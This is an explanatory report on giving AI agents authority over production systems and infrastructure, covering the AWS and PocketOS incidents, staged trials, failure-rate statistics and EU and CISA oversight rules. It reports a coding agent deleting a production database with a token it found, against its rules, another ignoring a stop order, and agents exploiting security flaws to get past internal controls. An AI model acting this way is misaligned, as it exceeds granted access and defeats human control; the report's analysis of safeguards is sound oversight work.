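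Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. A tool that common will play some part in many outages it did not cause. Coincidence is therefore a reasonable explanation when the tool was only open on an engineer's screen, but a weak one when the tool issued the command that led to the outage.

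After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack points out that AWS did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". The remedy fits Amazon's diagnosis, since the review applies to access and not only to the AI. The review would help most if the reviewer saw the exact commands, because an agent given access to fix a small fault may then delete the whole environment.

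### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. A coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026 (the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. He wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when he was still trying to recover the data and had contacted lawyers.

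The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the service for trying out changes, when a login credential did not match. Crane writes that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a way to do so and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent a single command that deleted the production data in nine seconds.

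The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the command but differ on much else.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
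| Access tokens | Every token could do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data | Railway also kept copies at another site; the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| The data | The newest recoverable copy was three months old | Railway recovered everything |

The last difference probably arose because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. Both may be partly right about tokens. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where they work, for example to one project, but not which operations they allow. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if Crane needed the token to manage addresses for the production service, even a token limited to that service might have allowed the deletion.

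The agent never reached Railway's approval step because it used the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately without asking for confirmation. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him plenty of time to undo the deletion. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

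The agent's written rules also prohibited running destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane argues that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the hosting company has to enforce limits in its own systems. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A limit or stop command is therefore not a safety envelope if it works only when the agent complies.

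When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. If that is accurate, the agent made the same kind of structure error as the planners at El Dorado. But the reply is weak evidence of what caused the action, much weaker than the command log, because the model generated it afterwards, in answer to an angry customer's question, and would probably have produced something apologetic whatever the cause.

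Kiro and Cursor are coding tools with wide access to an engineer's computer or account. Azure SRE Agent, an operations agent, would have refused to run a deletion, so the Kiro and Cursor incidents may be weak evidence of how often operations agents fail. But they show that an approval step protects a system only if every route to the dangerous action passes through it.

### What have researchers measured?

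Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for operations agents by how the researchers tested them.

| Grade | Test | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Prepared data or deliberately introduced faults | How accurate one method is compared with another |
| E2 | Records of real incidents, after the event | The same, on more realistic cases |
| E3 | A user study or use at a real organisation | That people use the system |
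| E4 | A controlled comparison on a live service | Whether recovery improves and what harm the agent does |

Of the 20 systems in the review that could not make changes, 14 only advised people and six could also investigate by themselves. Two other systems could make changes. The evidence for one was a user study, and the evidence for the other was tests in an artificial environment, so neither reached grade E4. A grade applies only to the part of a system that researchers tested. If a company uses an agent's data collector every day but has tested the agent's diagnoses only on old records, the diagnoses have grade E2.

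Bilal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a set of 185 sources. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and becomes much less complete as agents get closer to making changes. They describe each level of autonomy, $k$, by three things:

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k).$$

Here $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools the agent can use to inspect the system, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ is the set it can use to change the system, and $G_k$ is the set of checks it cannot bypass. Azure SRE Agent can have the same tools in both of its run modes, but $G_k$ includes an engineer's approval in only one of them. At PocketOS, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ contained a command that nobody knew about, and $G_k$ contained no check on that command.

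Networks already have some good candidates for $G_k$. Engineers use programs that calculate whether a new configuration would cut off part of a network or break a security rule, and these programs could check an agent's proposal as well as a person's. But Bilal and colleagues warn that the programs' success with older tools does not show that they work with an agent. They also urge caution about research on how people work with automation, because most of it comes from other fields, and pilots and nuclear operators may behave differently from an engineer who receives a well-written diagnosis in the middle of the night.

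### Should agents respond first?

Boris Tane, a software engineer, thinks that agents should answer alerts before people do. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that because human attention is scarce, companies set alerts only for problems large enough to justify waking an engineer, and ignore smaller warning signs. An agent could examine thousands of these signs, close the false alarms with a written reason, and investigate the rest. It would fix what it could and call an engineer only for new problems, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has an interest in its success.

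Some engineers already use language-model agents as advisers. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a colleague's message at 10 p.m. that about 44 automated tests had stopped running. He asked Claude, Anthropic's model, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a new feature that morning. This is a single success, reported by the company that sells the model, and it involved a system for testing software.

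Tane recommends a two-week trial. A team picks its noisiest alert, lets an agent with read access post a diagnosis before any engineer looks, and counts how often the engineers conclude something the agent did not. The trial takes little effort and can't damage anything directly, but it would make the agent look more accurate than it is unless the engineers recorded their own diagnosis before reading the agent's. Even then, the count could mislead, because most firings of a noisy alert are false alarms. If the alert fires 200 times and only one case is real, an agent that dismissed every firing would be right 199 times and still miss the real problem.

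Lorin Hochstein, who writes the Surfing Complexity blog, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but worries about what happens when they can't resolve one. Tane assumes that the agent will then call a person. Hochstein thinks it may instead keep trying repairs that make the problem worse. Engineers would then arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since. They might even have to work against an agent that is still making changes.

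He argues from control theory that a controller that can handle many different situations has to be complex, which makes it harder for people to predict. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because more capable agents may behave in even less familiar ways. As an example, he cites an OpenAI talk about agents that used unknown security flaws to get past internal controls, which led to incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were not running anyone's servers, so the case supports his claim about surprising behaviour better than his forecast about outages.

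The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can recognise that it doesn't understand a problem. The PocketOS agent guessed when it could have asked. Abdelwahab also writes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and get help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. Railway, however, had reason to emphasise the agent's part in the deletion. Simple automation can fail the same way, as when AWS's health checks kept removing working equipment. But engineers could predict what those checks would do next.

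Average results could hide the problem Hochstein describes. Suppose that agents take over 100 incidents that would each have taken an engineer an hour. They resolve 95, pass on four without touching them and make one worse. The company saves 95 hours of work, which is worthwhile only if that saving outweighs the extra harm in the last incident. It might if the incident involves a broken test system, but not if it involves the routing of emergency calls. The engineers who deal with that incident will also have had less practice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

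Tane and Hochstein disagree much less about agents that only investigate. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent with permission to make changes, while much of Tane's plan ends with a proposed fix that an engineer accepts or rejects. For agents that do make changes, Bilal and colleagues propose a budget that limits what the agent can do before it has to stop. A strict version would allow one repair. If the measurements did not improve, a separate program would withdraw the agent's write permission, call an engineer, and provide a list of every command the agent had run. This would sometimes stop an agent whose second attempt would have worked, and it would sometimes wake an engineer.

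## What must be shown before a system may act without approval?

Before an organisation removes an approval step, it needs evidence that the system can make that kind of change safely by itself. Microsoft advises watching its operations agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. This produces some evidence, but usually too little for a change that could injure people.

### Five stages of trial

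A cautious organisation gives a system more authority in stages. It starts with a *replay*, feeding measurements from past cases to the system and examining what it would have done. Then, in *shadow mode*, the system works from live data and records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. Advisory mode comes next, then veto mode, and finally automated mode for one narrow class of change.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
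|---|---|---|
| Replay | Gross errors, broken limits, past incidents that the program would have missed | What would have happened after a decision that nobody took |
| Shadow mode | Trouble with late or faulty live data; how often the program disagrees with operators | Who was right when they disagreed; the effects of the program's own actions |
| Advisory mode | Whether operators understand the advice; the results of advice they accept | The results of advice they reject; how the program performs unfiltered |
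| Veto mode | The results of nearly all decisions, at nearly full speed | Whether silence means agreement |
| Automated mode, one class | Results with no person filtering the decisions | Performance in rare conditions or on other kinds of change |

A shadow-mode trial never tests a sequence of a program's decisions, because the program's actions are not carried out. Suppose the program would connect a shunt reactor at 10:00 to lower the voltage, but the dispatcher does not. At 10:05 the program bases its next decision on a grid where the reactor is still disconnected. Each decision may look sensible, yet the trial could miss a program that would keep connecting and disconnecting the same reactor.

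Organisations often skip stages. Google's cooling program went from giving advice to direct control, and the published accounts describe no veto stage in between. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a roadmap for software that adjusts an industrial site's cyber-defences. The software starts in simulation, then moves to an advisory mode that records every acceptance and rejection of its advice. After that, it automates only passive, reversible actions such as extra logging. High-impact actions still need approval unless someone has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

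The roadmap also shows how narrow a class of change should be. Before deployment, engineers write down which equipment each action affects, its side effects, its maximum duration and how to reverse it. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" meets this standard, but "block suspicious traffic" is too broad.

Ghanem tested the design only in simulation. With it, attackers reached the industrial process in 3.3% of 1,000 simulated attacks, compared with 24.7% under fixed defences. With that many trials, the 3.3% figure is accurate to about one percentage point, but only for the simulated factory.

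### How many clean changes are enough?

Suppose that a system makes $n$ changes and none fails. If each change fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

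At 20 changes a day, a trial of two to four weeks covers 280 to 560 changes. If all of them succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.1% after two weeks or 0.5% after four. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the system needs about 30,000 changes without a failure, which would take just over four years. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 changes, or six and a half years.

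The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at exactly the target rate, an average of once in 10,000 changes, has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and many are not. Installing one patch on 1,000 identical servers is closer to one trial than to 1,000, because a fault in the patch would probably affect all of them. A controller may also fail mainly in unusual conditions. If a grid has ten stormy days a year, a four-year trial includes only about 800 changes made in storms. Even if none of these changes fails, the failure rate in storms could be nearly 0.4%, or 1 in 270.

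Using the same program at 20 similar sites would shorten the four years to 75 days. But those 75 days might all fall in summer, and the sites might differ in ways that matter.

The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the target. About 1.6% of the changes in the FCA's data on financial firms caused an incident. Showing that a system does better than that takes about 190 changes without an incident, which is a reasonable trial for software whose failures cause inconvenience. If a failure could kill someone, a company can seldom run a long enough trial.

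A safety envelope can reduce the number of trials needed. If an interlock independently blocks 99% of the dangerous commands that reach it, the controller must issue a dangerous command less than once in 100 changes to keep the combined rate below 1 in 10,000. Engineers could test the controller with about 300 changes, none of which may produce a dangerous command, and test the interlock by sending it 300 dangerous commands on a copy of the system. This would take about 600 trials instead of 30,000. The reduction disappears if the interlock and the controller share a faulty sensor.

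### Why approval records mislead

A long record in advisory mode does not by itself prove that approvals are unnecessary. The record reflects the combined performance of the system and its reviewers, who will no longer check changes before they are made once the system acts without approval.

Of 1,000 recommendations, the alert reviewer from the earlier calculation rejected six bad ones and about 20 good ones, and approved the other four bad ones. Therefore, 0.41% of the approved changes fail, compared with 1% without the reviewer.

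The record can look better still if some failures stay hidden, as an error in a signalling database can for weeks. If engineers have noticed only two of the four bad changes, the apparent failure rate is 0.2%. Rejections can make the record look worse, because nobody sees what the 20 good changes that were rejected would have done. A manager who counts every rejection as the program's mistake would calculate an error rate of 2.6%. Estimates from the same record can therefore range from 0.2% to 2.6% when the true rate is 1%.

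Planting faults can correct part of this. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, the four bad changes that got through are probably about 40% of the total, which gives the right answer of 10. But the estimate is sensitive to the catch rate, and at 80% the same four would imply 20 bad recommendations. Engineers can try a random sample of the rejected changes on a test copy of the system, or on the live system where a mistake would do little harm.

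A high approval rate is even weaker evidence than a low failure rate, because an operator can reach 100% by approving everything unread.

### When conditions change after the trial

A trial tests a system as it is at the time. Afterwards, a factory may open, a supplier may replace a sensor, or engineers may update the program. If the system is a language-model agent, the model's developer may also release a new version that responds differently to the same alert.

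Counting failures is a slow way to notice that performance has worsened. If the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a system that makes 20 changes a day will run for 50 days, on average, before its first failure. Engineers can detect the decline sooner by tracking how far measurements differ from the system's predictions and how often those measurements fall outside the range the trial covered.

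Permission to act should therefore lapse when the conditions under which it was granted change. A new sensor might send the program back to shadow mode for a week, and a new model might require the whole sequence again. After two years without approving changes, operators may also be less able to take over than they were during the trial, so the organisation has to retest them.

### What EU law requires

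The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight do not yet apply to infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the critical infrastructure that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment.

The list covers AI systems used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

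Under the amended definition, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. A supplier therefore cannot exempt a voltage controller from the law just by selling it as a way to save energy. But McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the category as a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

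Article 14 contains the oversight rules. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate, the supplier must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
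- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each change. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even then it allows exceptions. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. The last condition in the list can be difficult to meet, because stopping is not always safe. If a grid's voltage controller stops, for example, another may need to take over immediately.

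Some systems fall outside Article 14. For AI in products covered by aviation and railway safety laws, the Act's requirements apply only indirectly, when the EU writes new rules for those sectors. The 2026 amendments moved industrial machinery into the same group, and its own AI requirements are due to apply by 2 August 2028. Older systems are also largely exempt. If a private grid company installs a controller before December 2027, the Act will apply to the controller only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

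### What the guidance recommends

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes closer to describing a trial. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other bodies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes.

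It recommends testing an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then on the live plant. It advises companies to limit how much active control AI has without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It also advises them to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

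CISA also wants logs to identify an AI system separately from any human user, so that it is clear afterwards whether an engineer or an agent issued a command. It suggests training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. The document does not specify how many successful changes are enough or what failure rate a system has to beat.

Sharma and Pursiainen describe two technical documents from international standards bodies, one from 2024 on placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment and another on how people can observe a system and take back control. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

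The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes levels of autonomy. At the first level, AI offers insight that does not affect a plant's safety or control. At the second, it makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person checks them and carries them out. At the third, the system makes decisions and acts under human supervision, and at the fourth it does so with no human intervention. The second level is advisory mode, and the third covers both veto mode and supervised automated mode. The Commission calls these levels notional. It uses them to plan for closer scrutiny of more autonomous systems, and they do not authorize anyone to operate such a system.

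### Can people do what the rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green surveys 40 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms, and that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask. He concludes that such policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and he wants agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

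Green's demand for evidence applies just as well to a control room, although he writes about government decisions, such as which defendants to release before trial. In those decisions an official may never learn whether the algorithm was right, whereas a plant operator can often check a recommendation against a gauge. But students in the flight experiments had gauges too, and they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions.

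Article 14 is open to the same criticism where it relies on awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Skitka's experiment supports this concern, since explaining the bias to students reduced it but did not eliminate it. The 2026 amendments also relaxed a general duty to train staff, so companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

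Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have enough power to intervene in the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help explain earlier failures. FirstEnergy's dispatchers had the power to cut demand but did not know that their alarms had stopped. An operator whose veto countdown is too short has little real power to intervene, even with a stop button. A dispatcher at the end of a double shift may lack the self-control to keep checking.

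The conditions are a useful list of things to test, but they do not set a passing mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a control room has a stop button, while an experiment could plant 50 faults during ordinary shifts on a simulator and count how often operators press the button in time. The experiment is much closer to what the Act requires, because people must be able to oversee a system "effectively".

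### Applying the criteria to three changes

Five properties of a change largely determine how much authority a system should have over it: whether the change is reversible, how much time there is to decide, how far the damage could spread if it goes wrong, how good the data on the infrastructure's state are, and how many such changes there are. The table applies these properties to three typical cases.

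| | Routine server patch | Grid voltage adjustment | New railway signalling database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Usually good, if the old version is intact | Good for the switch, poor for any generators that have disconnected | Staff can reload the old file, but trains may already have used the new one |
| Time to decide | Days, or hours for an urgent flaw | Seconds to minutes | Weeks or months |
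| Blast radius | Small, with a staged rollout | A region or more | Every train on the line |
| State data | Good; each server reports its own condition | Frequent, but may omit the reserves available | Depends on whether the file matches the real track |
| Volume | Thousands a month | Many a day | A few a year |
| Suitable mode | Automated | Automated within limits that people approve | Advisory |

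The server patch is the best candidate for automated mode. A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad patch, and each small group of servers provides more evidence. People still need to decide which servers count as routine. A server that routes emergency calls is not routine, even if it runs the same software as the others.

A mistake in the voltage adjustment could have widespread effects, which would normally favour requiring approval, but in an emergency there may be no time for it. These concerns are easier to reconcile if dispatchers approve the day's voltage plan and its limits, and a controller switches equipment within them. The company could run the controller in shadow mode for a year to cover every season, and test it on recordings of past disturbances, including the morning of the Iberian blackout. At 20 adjustments a day, this trial alone could not show a failure rate below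 about 1 in 2,400, so the controller would also need separate limits and a fallback.

That controller may not need AI. CISA advises companies to consider first whether an established technology would work, and a simple device that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a fixed level is much easier to test than an AI controller. Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that a system may have to switch between modes. For example, a grid could use automatic switching on an ordinary day and require approval while engineers restore power after a blackout.

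The signalling database should stay in advisory mode, partly because the delay does little harm and partly because no trial could be long enough. A railway that installs four databases a year would need 75 years without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 7,500 years to show 1 in 10,000, so its engineers have to verify each database directly, for example by comparing every speed limit with a new survey of the track and then running a test train. Software can do much of the comparison, and will probably find more mismatches than a tired engineer. The person who signs off the database should check what the test train received, because the screen in the control centre was wrong on the Cambrian line.
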